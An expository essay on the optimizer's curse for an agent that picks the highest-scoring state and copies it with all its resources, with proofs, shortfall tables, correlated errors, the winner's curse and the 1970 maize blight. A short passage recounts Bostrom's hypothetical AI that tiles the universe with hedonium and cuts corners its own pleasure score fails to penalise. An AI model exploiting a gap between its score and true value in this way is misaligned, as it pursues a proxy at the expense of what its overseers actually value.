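# The optimizer's curse when one top-scoring state is copied everywhere

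## Choosing one state and copying it: the setting

The optimizer's curse is that when someone scores many options with imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest score, that score is on average higher than the option is worth. The usual examples are single choices, such as which project a firm should fund. The effect matters in a different way when the chooser can copy the selected option and uses all its resources to do so. Writers on the far future have described a civilisation or an artificial intelligence that looks for the best possible life or experience and then fills all the space it can reach with copies of it.

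### The choice

An agent has N units of resources and a list of K candidate states. A state here is any configuration that resources can produce repeatedly, such as a type of life, an experience or a design. One unit of resources pays for one copy of any state. (If some states cost more than others, the agent compares value per unit of resources instead of value per copy, and the reasoning below goes through unchanged.)

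Every state has a true value, μ, which is what one unit of it is really worth; μ_i is the true value of candidate i. The agent cannot observe μ_i directly. It has an estimate, V_i, which equals μ_i plus some error, and the typical size of the error is its standard deviation, σ. Suppose a state is worth 10, σ is 2, and the agent could score that state afresh thousands of times. If the errors follow the normal bell curve, about two thirds of the scores would fall between 8 and 12. Any particular score could be badly wrong, but the average would be close to 10. Such an estimate is called unbiased, which means that the error averages zero for each state taken by itself, before anyone has picked a favourite.

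The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 8 or 12 has an expected value of 10. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the expected total, so it is indifferent between that gamble and a certain 10.

The agent's objective must also be additive, meaning that it sums the value of every unit, so the thousandth copy of a state counts for as much as the first. Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024) treats additivity as a central dividing line in axiology, the part of philosophy that asks which outcomes are better than which. Additive theories make the value of a world the sum of what each individual in it contributes, as total utilitarianism does with wellbeing, while in non-additive theories such as average utilitarianism, the contribution of one more life depends on who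 else exists.

### Why everything goes to one state

Suppose for the moment that the agent knows every true value. Let w_i be the fraction of its resources that goes to state i, so that the fractions are never negative and add up to one. State i then exists in N·w_i copies, each worth μ_i, and the whole is worth

Total = N·w_1·μ_1 + N·w_2·μ_2 + … + N·w_K·μ_K = N·Σ w_i μ_i.

The sum on the right is a weighted average of the true values μ_i, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The total therefore cannot exceed N times the largest μ_i. The agent reaches this maximum by giving the best state a weight of one and every other state zero.

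With 1,000 units and three states A, B and C worth 10, 9 and 6 per unit, allocating everything to A yields 10,000, while an even three-way division yields about 8,333. Moving a unit from A to B loses 1, and moving a unit from A to C loses 4, no matter how many units have already moved. Economists call this a corner solution because the optimum lies at a corner of the diagram of all possible divisions, which is a triangle for three states.

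The agent should put everything into A however small A's lead is, although if B were worth 9.999, the agent would lose very little by doing otherwise. It can mix states without loss only if they tie exactly for first place.

The optimum is at a corner because returns do not diminish. If the value of n copies of a state grew with the square root of n, so that A contributed 10√n, B 9√n and C 6√n, the best division would put roughly 46 per cent of the resources into A, 37 per cent into B and 17 per cent into C. The optimum can also move away from the corner if unit costs rise with quantity or if states make one another more valuable. The additive case with a fixed cost per unit has none of these features.

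The same argument appears, without the algebra, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-run future go well. The essay considers moral views on which achievable value grows in proportion to resources. On such views, the world can be divided into parcels of space and time that, if large enough, contribute to the total value independently of each other. Some arrangement is therefore the most "value-efficient", and the best possible future contains as many copies of it as resources allow. The essay leaves the size of that arrangement open. It might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. For N, the essay gives a figure of 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect.

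How much an agent loses by dividing its resources among several states depends on how far the best state is ahead of the rest. Forethought expects the lead to be large, because value per unit of resources probably follows a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few options are far better than almost all the others. Part of the evidence is a preliminary survey that asked people to compare the two most intense experiences of their lives. More than half rated the first at least twice as intense as the second. If value per unit of resources followed the same ratio, an agent that put half its resources into the runner-up would lose a quarter of the attainable total. But remembered intensity is weak evidence about the value per unit of resources of minds that nobody has yet built. The corner solution, which puts all resources into the best state, holds whether or not the tail is fat.

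### Hedonium and the repeated experience

The idea of a future made of one repeated thing is older than these essays. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagined a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might spend the rest of time, everywhere it could reach, "replaying a single highly optimized experience". Yudkowsky meant this as a warning that the future may lose nearly all its worth if a powerful agent's goals omit one component of human value.

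Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect the repetition. Anyone who must choose repeatedly among options of unknown quality faces a trade-off between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best one already known). In Yudkowsky's account, human boredom is one evolved way of handling that trade-off, and people have come to value it for its own sake. Most possible agents that maximize expected value would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend most of their time on "the best alternative found so far". Because the agent stops searching at some point, the option it repeats may not be the best there is.

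A more specific version of the picture involves hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. According to the EA Forum's entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay. Some writers use "utilitronium" for the same idea, or more broadly for whatever a utilitarian considers the ultimate bearer of value. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) described an AI with pleasure as its only final goal, which would lead it to "tile the universe with 'hedonium'". The AI might first turn matter into hardware optimized for computation and then run digital minds on it in states of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out whatever pleasure does not require, perhaps memory, language and sensory perception. It might also simulate the minds coarsely, or replace frequently repeated computations with a lookup table.

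In Bostrom's account, the AI takes only the shortcuts that do not spoil the pleasure according to its own definition of pleasure. That definition supplies the score V, and nothing guarantees that V matches μ. If a lookup table eliminated the experience but the loss did not affect V, the design would use fewer resources and so score higher per unit, even though it was worth nothing.

According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people consider a universe of hedonium a fine outcome, while others cite its unattractiveness as evidence that happiness is not the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The optimum need not be the most intense pleasure possible. As Simon Knutsson (2017) pointed out in a reply to Shulman, a hedonistic utilitarian wants the most total pleasure from the available resources, and many mild pleasures might add up to more than a few extreme ones.

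Knutsson's main complaint is that nobody has explained what one unit of pleasure is, and that without such an account it is unclear whether "pleasure per joule" means anything. The objection applies to every μ in the arithmetic above, because adding values and multiplying them by N makes sense only if value comes in quantities that can be added. The corner solution assumes this, and someone who denies it has no reason to accept the conclusion, with or without noise in the estimates.

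### The Monoculture Recommendation

In April 2026, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, by the philosopher William MacAskill working with Christian Tarsney, presented a more general argument for the conclusion and named it the Monoculture Recommendation. It says that, given fixed resources for creating lives, no population is better than one made up only of exact copies of a few beings. MacAskill regards this as a serious problem for the theories that imply it, which he illustrates by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ enormously in form, personality, interests and accomplishments, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill finds Variety intuitively better, but almost all prominent theories of population ethics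 accept two principles that together imply Homogeneity is better.

Under the first principle, Pareto, one world is better than another containing the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under the second, Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are. In a simple case, Variety has only three people, with welfare levels of 100, 98 and 97. A third world, Variety*, has the same three people leading their different lives, but with everyone raised to 100. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety. Homogeneity consists of three copies of the first person, so it also has three lives at 100, and by Anonymity it is as good as Variety*. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

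This argument is more general than the corner solution because it doesn't assume that value is additive. Homogeneity has higher total wellbeing (300 against 295) and higher average wellbeing. Critical-level views, which count only the welfare above some fixed threshold in each life, also rank it higher. Egalitarians have no grounds to object either, since Homogeneity is perfectly equal. MacAskill concludes that any theory based only on welfare levels will either favour Homogeneity or treat the two worlds as incomparable.

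The theories can still differ over which life to copy. Suppose one life has a welfare of 100 and requires ten units of resources, while another has a welfare of 20 and requires one. A total utilitarian gets 10 per unit from the first and 20 per unit from the second, and so fills the world with copies of the second. An average utilitarian prefers the first because its welfare is higher and the number of lives doesn't matter. When the objective is additive, N copies are worth N times as much as one, so the right quantity to maximize is value per unit of resources.

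One objection is that copies could not have lives as good as the original's. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter summary of the essay argued that if everyone is a duplicate of one person from Variety, then the friends and partners in that person's life do not exist, and the relationships are an illusion. On theories that count real relationships as part of a good life, the duplicates are worse off than the original was. The objection works against copying single people but is much weaker against copying in general. A commenter on MacAskill's later reply to critics observed that at a large enough scale one can find units that include their own relationships, and copy those. An agent could reproduce a whole community, or an improved Earth. The same commenter thought that this would be far less disturbing than a universe of identical individuals. That may well be right, but the agent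 would still be choosing one state and repeating it. MacAskill's phrase "small number of beings" already allows for copying a group.

Other readers accepted that Homogeneity is the best possible future, a response that MacAskill called "totally fair". He rejects that conclusion and proposes the Saturation View, a theory on which near-duplicates add less and less value.

### From known values to estimates

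Past societies never faced a clean choice between Variety and Homogeneity. MacAskill expects that digital minds could change this. A civilisation would search possible designs for minds that produce an unusually large amount of welfare from their resources. It would then copy and rerun the chosen mind with perfect fidelity, in enormous numbers.

Finding the best state is a measurement problem, unlike copying and mass-producing it, which are engineering problems. In the comparison of Variety with Homogeneity, MacAskill stipulates who is best off, and the proof starts from given welfare levels. The corner solution likewise assumes that the agent knows which μ_i is largest and can put all the weight on it. A real searcher can't observe welfare directly and would also face a very large number of candidates. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds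 of biological creatures as a small corner of the space of minds that technology could create. For each candidate, the searcher would have to judge how good it is to be that mind, using a theory of what makes a life good and a measurement of whether the design delivers it, either of which could be wrong.

The agent has only the scores to go on, so it picks the candidate with the highest estimate and copies it, using all N units on that candidate. In the example with A, B and C, whose true values are 10, 9 and 6, suppose the estimates are 9.1, 11.3 and 6.4. Errors of this size are ordinary when σ is 2. The agent copies B a thousand times, expects a total value of 11,300 and gets 9,000.

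The agent picked the second-best state, B, and so received 1,000 less than it would have by copying A. It also received 2,300 less than it expected, and it would have been overconfident by that amount even if B had been the best state on the list. Splitting evenly would not have helped here, since it yields only 8,333. This is one invented draw, and a different set of errors could have left the agent pleasantly surprised. The optimizer's curse is the claim that, over many such searches, the surprises do not cancel out, even though every estimate on the list is unbiased.

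## Why the highest of many estimates is too high

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that an agent who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect, on average, to get less than that estimate, and they named the effect. Their field is decision analysis, which helps organisations compare courses of action by estimating the expected value of each. They suggested that the effect may be one reason decision makers become sceptical of such analyses after comparing forecasts with results.

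### The proof

Let i* be the winner and j the truly best state, so that in the earlier example i* is B and j is A. Whatever the scores turn out to be,

V_i* − μ_i* ≥ V_i* − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The expression on the left is the shortfall, the winner's estimate minus its true value. Replacing μ_i* with μ_j cannot increase it, because no state has a higher true value than j. Then replacing V_i* with V_j cannot increase it either, because no state has a higher estimate than the winner. The last expression is the error in the estimate of the truly best state, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The shortfall is never less than this error, so its average cannot be negative. Ben-Haim (2019) presents the argument this way in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. In the example, the three expressions equal 2.3, 1.3 and −0.9.

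The winner's error averages more than zero, even though every estimate on the list is unbiased, because the errors help decide which state is i*. A state is more likely to win when its error is positive, so positive errors are over-represented when it wins. This bias doesn't affect j, because the true values determine which state is j before any state is scored.

The argument works for noise of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent. The average shortfall is positive unless the truly best state always gets the top score, alone or in a tie.

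In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose among the treatments in an experiment, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) divide the shortfall into two parts. The first is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option, V_i* − μ_j. The second is regret, μ_j − μ_i*, the value the agent loses by not choosing the best option. For B, the shortfall of 2.3 consists of 1.3 of overestimate and 1.0 of regret. Only the regret is value the agent could have had, since no state on the list was worth 11.3. Regret depends only on which state the agent picks, so subtracting 2 from every estimate would make the forecast less optimistic but leave the choice and the regret unchanged.

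### How large the shortfall is

Suppose that all K states have the same true value and that the errors in their estimates are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. Regret is then zero whichever state the agent picks, so the whole shortfall comes from overestimation.

With two candidates, the higher error equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in expectation, and two independent normal errors are 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, apart on average, so the expected shortfall is half that distance, about 0.56σ. In Smith and Winkler's figures for longer lists, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the expected shortfall rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

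| Number of candidates | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |

If σ is 2, as in the example, an agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good states will overestimate that state by about 3.1 per unit on average. It will underestimate the state only if all ten errors are negative, which happens on average once in 1,024 searches.

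No simple exact formula seems to cover every K, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), but for large K the expected shortfall grows like σ√(2 ln K), where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that a normal error exceeds a level t shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2σ²), and the largest of K errors tends to lie near the level that about one error in K exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2σ²) equal to 1/K and solving for t gives σ√(2 ln K).

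This approximation is somewhat too high for any search of realistic size. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof that the average can never exceed it, even if the errors are correlated. With a correction term from *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), the approximation gives about 3.3σ for a thousand candidates, 4.9σ for a million and 6.1σ for a billion. The shortfall from searching a billion equally good states is only about four times that from searching ten.

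That slow growth is a property of normal noise. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) collects upper limits on the effect for noise of any shape. For independent, identically distributed errors, a result from 1954 puts the limit at σ(K − 1)/√(2K − 1). This is 2.1σ for ten candidates, not far above the 1.54σ for normal noise, but about 707σ for a million candidates. Only a peculiar distribution, different for each K, reaches the limit, so a shortfall of that size is unlikely. Still, predicting the shortfall of a very large search requires knowing how often very large errors occur, which σ alone does not determine.

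### When the best state is well ahead

The shortfall is largest when all the states have the same true value. It equals the winner's error, which cannot be larger than the largest error on the list, and among equally good states the one with the largest error always wins. If the true values differ, a good state can win with a modest error.

To measure this, Smith and Winkler took three states with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and estimated each with independent normal noise of standard deviation one. The numbers they published in 2006 were wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the error to their simulation model and credits Tim Nieman with pointing it out. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the original numbers.

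| Spacing Δ, in units of σ | Expected shortfall (corrected) | Figure printed in 2006 | Chance that the best state wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 98% |

The wrong figures closely match the correct ones with regret left out. At a spacing of 2, the best state fails to score highest 8 per cent of the time, and the winner is then nearly always the state 2 below it, so the expected regret is about 0.16. Subtracting that from the correct shortfall of 0.21 leaves 0.05, the printed figure. The other rows also match to within rounding. So the 2006 column seems to show how far the winner's estimate exceeds the value of the best state, rather than the value of the state chosen.

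The correction is a reason to take the effect more seriously. With the corrected figures, a spacing of one standard deviation removes little more than a third of the shortfall, compared with about three quarters in the original figures, even though the agent now picks the right state nearly three times in four.

The size of the shortfall depends on how far apart the states' true values are relative to σ. Forethought expects a few states to be far better than almost all the others. If that is correct, the shortfall would tend to be small, because the best state might be many standard deviations better than its rivals. But estimates of how good it is to be some unfamiliar kind of mind could easily be wrong by as much as the states differ. A wide search may also find many close variants of the same good design, with nearly equal true values, and choosing among those puts the agent back near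 the top row of the table.

### Errors common to all the candidates

The estimates of different candidates often rest on the same assumptions. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing several plans for developing an oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but no plan gains an advantage over the others.

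An example with two states of equal true value illustrates the point. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, both estimates are low a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one is high and the agent picks it, so it overestimates the winner 75 per cent of the time, and its average error across all cases is an overestimate of d/2. If the errors always agree, the two estimates are equal and the agent cannot favour a high one. It overestimates 50 per cent of the time, and its average error is zero. The worst case for the agent is when the errors always disagree, because one estimate is always high and the agent overestimates by d every time.

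For normal errors with standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair of candidates, *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) shows that the expected shortfall is exactly what it would be for independent errors with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). When ρ is positive, each error can be treated as the sum of a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate, and only the specific part affects which candidate wins. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effective standard deviation, so with three equally good states the expected shortfall falls from 0.85σ to about 0.42σ.

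Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect on real data by running eight configurations of one language model, with different prompts and sampling settings, on 4,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro test. They treated each configuration's accuracy on all 4,000 questions as its true accuracy, then simulated picking the best configuration using a sample of 64 questions, 20,000 times. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, the average excess was 21.4 points.

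Part of that difference comes from sample size, since a score based on eight questions is noisier than one based on 64. The average size of the largest error among the eight is a cleaner measure. It was 4.7 times as large with separate questions, and sample size accounts for a factor of about 2.8. Most of the rest arises because a hard set of shared questions lowers everyone's score together.

An agent comparing possible minds would probably judge all of them by one theory of welfare. This gives similar protection only to the extent that a mistake in the theory raises every score by the same amount. A faulty definition of pleasure, as in Bostrom's example, would instead raise the scores of some designs much more than others, and the agent would select those designs.

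Correlation between the errors also lowers only the average shortfall. In the two-state example, if the two errors are always equal, the agent still has an even chance of overestimating by d. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many decisions, but an agent that makes a single choice for all its resources has only one error, with no others to offset it.

### The winner's curse

A related idea appeared earlier in work on auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned the industry so little. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, and each has an unbiased estimate of its value from its experts. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner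 is likely to be a company whose experts guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) turned the argument into a formal model and found that it held more generally.

In an auction, many bidders each estimate the value of the same tract, while the agent here estimates the values of many objects by itself. The statistics are much the same, because in both cases the outcome depends on the highest of many noisy estimates. The auction corresponds to the case of equal true values, where choosing the highest estimate overstates the value most.

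A winning bidder, though, can lose money outright, because the price it pays depends on its own estimate. Thaler distinguishes this from a milder version of the curse, in which the tract is worth less than the experts thought but may still be profitable. Only the milder version applies to the copying agent, because it uses its N units whichever state it picks. The agent can also regret passing over a better state on its list, whereas the bidders had only one tract to win.

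Bidders also have to think about one another. A bidder with more rivals has to bid higher to win, but also has reason to bid lower, because beating many rivals is stronger evidence of having overestimated. Thaler notes that the winner's curse cannot occur if all the bidders are rational, since each would allow for this in advance. A single agent has no rivals and only has to lower its own estimates, and Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian methods for doing so.

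In practice people find the adjustment hard. In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' tendency to guess low.

The evidence from the oil leases is less clear. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969 found that 62 per cent were dry and only 22 per cent made a profit. Another, which used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, found that the companies would have made money overall, but that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

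### Selection by a single chooser

Other writers had described the single chooser's version before 2006. In 1974 Keith Brown pointed out that if a firm considers many investment projects and funds only a few, the funded projects will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections for the full set are unbiased. In 1984 Harrison and March discussed "postdecision surprise" and showed that people should expect disappointment whenever a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Thaler applied their result to hiring. The more candidates a university department interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely the hire is to fall short of the department's expectations.

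Berman and colleagues note that writers on experiments use both "winner's curse" and "optimizer's curse" for the error a single decision maker makes when picking the best performer.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, cites a survey in which 80 per cent of financial officers at large American companies thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of those surveyed, 37 per cent believed that the overstatement was deliberate and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. Both explanations may often be right. But even if forecasters were honest and competent, the forecasts for approved projects would tend to be too high, because firms approve the projects with the highest forecasts.

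## What copying does to the error, and what splitting does

The shortfall is an amount per unit of resources, and so far it has not depended on the number of units, N. An agent that copies the winner makes the same mistake N times, but large numbers usually make outcomes more predictable. For example, an insurer with a thousand houses can forecast its losses, relative to their size, much better than an insurer with one. Whether copying offers similar safety depends on whether the copies go wrong separately or together.

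### Accidents and misjudgements

Copies of the same state may turn out differently. Let copy k of state i be worth μ_i + a_k, where a_k is an accident that affects only that copy, such as a hardware fault or a stroke of luck. The accidents are independent of one another, average zero and have a standard deviation of α. The agent is also unsure of μ_i itself. Let s be the standard deviation of the uncertainty about μ_i that remains after the agent has scored the state. Then N copies are worth

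Total = N·μ_i + (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N).

The accidents are independent, each with a standard deviation of α, so their variances add up to N·α² and their sum has a standard deviation of α√N. The other term, N·μ_i, is one unknown number multiplied by N, so its standard deviation is N·s. If the agent overestimates μ_i by 0.5, it overestimates the total for a thousand copies by 500, because all of them have the same μ_i.

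Suppose α is 1 and s is 0.71. For a single copy, accidents are the larger source of uncertainty. For a thousand copies, the standard deviation is about 32 from accidents and about 707 from the misjudgement. The two combine as √(707² + 32²), which is about 708, so the accidents hardly matter. For a million copies, the standard deviation is 1,000 from accidents and about 707,000 from the misjudgement.

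Dividing the total by N gives the average value per copy, which has a standard deviation of √(s² + α²/N). As N grows, the accidents' contribution, α²/N, shrinks towards zero, while s² stays the same. Suppose a state has an expected value of 1.09 per copy. If the agent knew μ_i exactly and only accidents were left, a single copy would have a 14 per cent chance of having negative value, and a thousand copies together would have practically no chance. If there were no accidents and the agent were uncertain about μ_i with a standard deviation of 0.71, the chance would be about 6 per cent for any number of copies.

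Very accurate copying can even turn bad luck into an error that every copy shares. If a civilisation reran one digital mind with perfect fidelity, as Forethought imagines, each rerun would repeat any bad luck in the original run, so it would no longer average out.

### Dividing the resources among several states

Errors about different states can offset one another if they are independent. Suppose the agent divides its N units equally among m states and is unsure of each by the same amount, s. Each state receives N/m units, so the uncertainty about that state adds a standard deviation of (N/m)·s to the total, which is a variance of N²s²/m². Adding up m of these gives N²s²/m, and the standard deviation of the total is

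N·s/√m.

Splitting among four states halves the spread, and splitting among sixteen halves it again. The spread still grows in proportion to N, because only increasing the number of different states reduces it.

For an unequal split with weights w_1 to w_m, the same reasoning gives a spread of N·s·√(w_1² + … + w_m²). Giving a small share to other states therefore reduces the spread only slightly. If an agent keeps half its resources in the top-scoring state, the spread is still at least half of what copying gives, however finely the agent divides the rest.

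### An example with ten candidates

Suppose the agent has 1,000 units and ten candidate states. True values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ = 1, so half of all possible states are worse than nothing, as a life with more suffering than happiness might be. The estimates add independent noise with a standard deviation of σ = 1.

The estimates vary more than the true values because they also include noise. Their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's estimate averages about 2.18. An agent that accepts that estimate without correction expects a total of about 2,180.

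The agent gets about 1,090 on average. True values and errors vary equally in this example, so on average half of a high estimate is real value and half is noise, a special case of the shrinkage formula. The result therefore falls short of the estimate by about 1,090 too. With perfect knowledge the agent would always copy the best of the ten states and get about 1,540, so about 450 of the shortfall is regret and the other 640 is overestimate.

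After the agent sees the estimates, its remaining uncertainty about each state is s = 0.71, so the total from copying has a standard deviation of 707. The table compares copying the top-scoring state with splitting equally among the highest-scoring states.

| States that share the resources | Total implied by the estimates | Average total delivered | Standard deviation, given the estimates | Chance of a negative total |
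|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 2,180 | 1,090 | 707 | 9% |
| Top 2 | 1,800 | 900 | 500 | 7% |
| Top 3 | 1,510 | 750 | 408 | 7% |
| Top 5 | 1,050 | 520 | 316 | 10% |
| All 10 | 0 | 0 | 224 | 50% |

Copying has exactly a one in eleven chance of producing a negative total. The winner's true value is half its estimate plus a remainder that the agent cannot predict. Across searches, the ten half-estimates are independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the remainder is an eleventh draw from the same curve. The total is negative only if the remainder is negative and larger in size than the highest half-estimate. Because the curve is symmetric, this is as likely as the eleventh draw being the highest of the eleven. The agent also gets more than it expected in one search out of eleven.

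The percentages in the last column cover all searches, including those in which no candidate scores well. If the scores exactly match their averages, the chance of a negative total is about 6 per cent for copying and 3 per cent for splitting among the top three. Splitting looks more protective in that typical case than it is overall, because many of the bad outcomes come from searches in which the whole list was poor, including the runners-up.

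Splitting does not remove the optimizer's curse. In every row except the last, the agent expects twice what it gets. Kettunen and Salo (2017) describe the same effect in organisations that fund several projects, where the sum of the estimates tends to exceed what the portfolio delivers. The even split among all ten states avoids the curse because it ignores the scores, so it also gains nothing from them.

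When the agent switches from copying the top state to splitting among the top three, the shortfall falls from 1,090 to 750, mainly because the agent expects less. The average total also falls, by about 340, or nearly a third, and the standard deviation falls by about 300. Copying gives the larger total in roughly 70 per cent of searches. Whether the lower spread is worth the lower average depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

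A smaller spread also doesn't always make a negative total less likely. Splitting evenly among all ten states gives the smallest standard deviation in the table but the largest chance of a negative total, because the average is zero. That chance is lowest when splitting among two or three states, but only about two percentage points lower than with copying.

### When the states share a mistake

These figures assume that the agent's errors about different states are independent. The results can change if they aren't, as in the earlier example of two equally good states whose estimates are each too high or too low by d. If the errors are independent, they cancel in an even split half the time. If they always have the same sign, the split is wrong by d every time, just as copying is. If they always have opposite signs, the split delivers exactly what the agent expected.

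More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the remaining errors for any two states. Each of the m states still contributes a variance of N²s²/m², and each pair adds a further 2ρN²s²/m². There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the standard deviation of an equal split is

N·s·√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

The term containing m shrinks as the agent adds states, but ρ stays the same. If s is still 0.71 and ρ is 0.5, splitting among three states gives a standard deviation of about 577, compared with 408 for independent errors. Ten states reduce it only to about 524, and adding more can't bring it below 500. At a correlation of 0.75, the lower limit is about 612, so even unlimited splitting would remove less than a seventh of the spread.

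Correlated errors therefore lower the average shortfall, but they also limit how much splitting can help, because splitting does not remove a shared error. If an agent considers ten designs for digital minds and is wrong that such minds have experiences at all, all ten may be worthless. To reduce that risk, the agent would have to include states whose value does not depend on the same assumption.

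### The maize epidemic of 1970

The failure of much of the American maize crop in 1970 is a well-documented case of a selected trait, copied very widely, with a hidden flaw. Hybrid maize seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, so the seed producer has to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. For decades this meant removing their tassels, which carry the male flowers. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm didn't need detasseling because they produce no viable pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus.

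The trait saved labour, and seed companies used it widely from the early 1960s. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the maize grown in 1970 had it. American farmers had about 26.8 million hectares of maize in 1969, based on figures in the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). If the area was similar in 1970, one type of cytoplasm covered about 23 to 24 million hectares.

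Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, had done little damage in the United States before the arrival of race T, a new form of the fungus that was unusually destructive to plants with the Texas cytoplasm. Race T was discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and first appeared in the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the Midwest, in 1969 (Bruns 2017, *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*). In 1970 it spread through the southeastern states between February and June and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August.

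In July forecasters expected 83.1 bushels per acre, but by December the estimated yield was 71.7, about 14 per cent lower. Bauer estimates that total production fell about 700 million bushels short of the 4.8 billion forecast, but drought caused part of the shortfall. Bruns puts the loss from the blight at 15 per cent of the crop, worth $1.0 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) estimates about 16 per cent, or some $8 billion in current money. Some sources, including Shike's *When the Corn Died*, give 25 per cent, well above these estimates.

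The case closely matches the arithmetic of shared error. Hail or poor soil affects some fields and spares others, so a large crop averages out much of that damage. But nearly the whole crop shared a susceptibility to race T, so planting more of it gave no protection. The plants were susceptible because of one gene, T-urf13, in their mitochondria, the structures in the cytoplasm that supply a cell with energy (Condon, Leng and colleagues, 2013, *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*).

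Growers had split their land among many hybrids, but the fungus still attacked them because seed companies had put the same cytoplasm into most of them. The National Research Council concludes more generally that crops can differ a great deal genetically and still be vulnerable together if they share one trait. In the terms used above, the apparent number of states, m, was large, but the correlation between their errors was high.

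The resemblance to the optimizer's curse is much weaker. Seed companies chose the Texas cytoplasm because it saved labour, which it did, and not because a lucky field trial had exaggerated its resistance to blight. Their assessment did not cover its susceptibility to race T. Repeating the same trials would have reduced sampling noise, but could not have revealed a weakness to a fungus that was absent from the plots. The episode is good evidence of what copying does to a shared flaw, but little evidence of how often choosing the highest score picks out a flawed candidate.

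A different test might have given a warning. The University of Wisconsin's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) contains the recollections of Gayle Worf, a plant pathologist who investigated another fungal disease, yellow leaf blight, in the state from 1967. Worf and a colleague, Deane Arny, planted pairs of inbred lines that were identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with the Texas cytoplasm were susceptible to the blight, while the others were resistant. At a meeting in autumn 1968, Worf advised seed producers to return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites, and the chief distributor of inbred seed attacked the suggestion in front of everyone. The trade therefore had evidence two years before the epidemic that the cytoplasm could affect disease resistance, though the evidence concerned a different fungus.

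Balint-Kurti and Pataky regard the epidemic as an unlucky result of a technology that made seed production more efficient, rather than as a grievous mistake by breeders, which is the usual account. Worf's experiment makes the outcome look less like pure bad luck. Still, we can't judge from one terrible season whether adopting the cytoplasm was a poor decision, because that also depends on the savings in other years and on how likely such a fungus seemed at the time.

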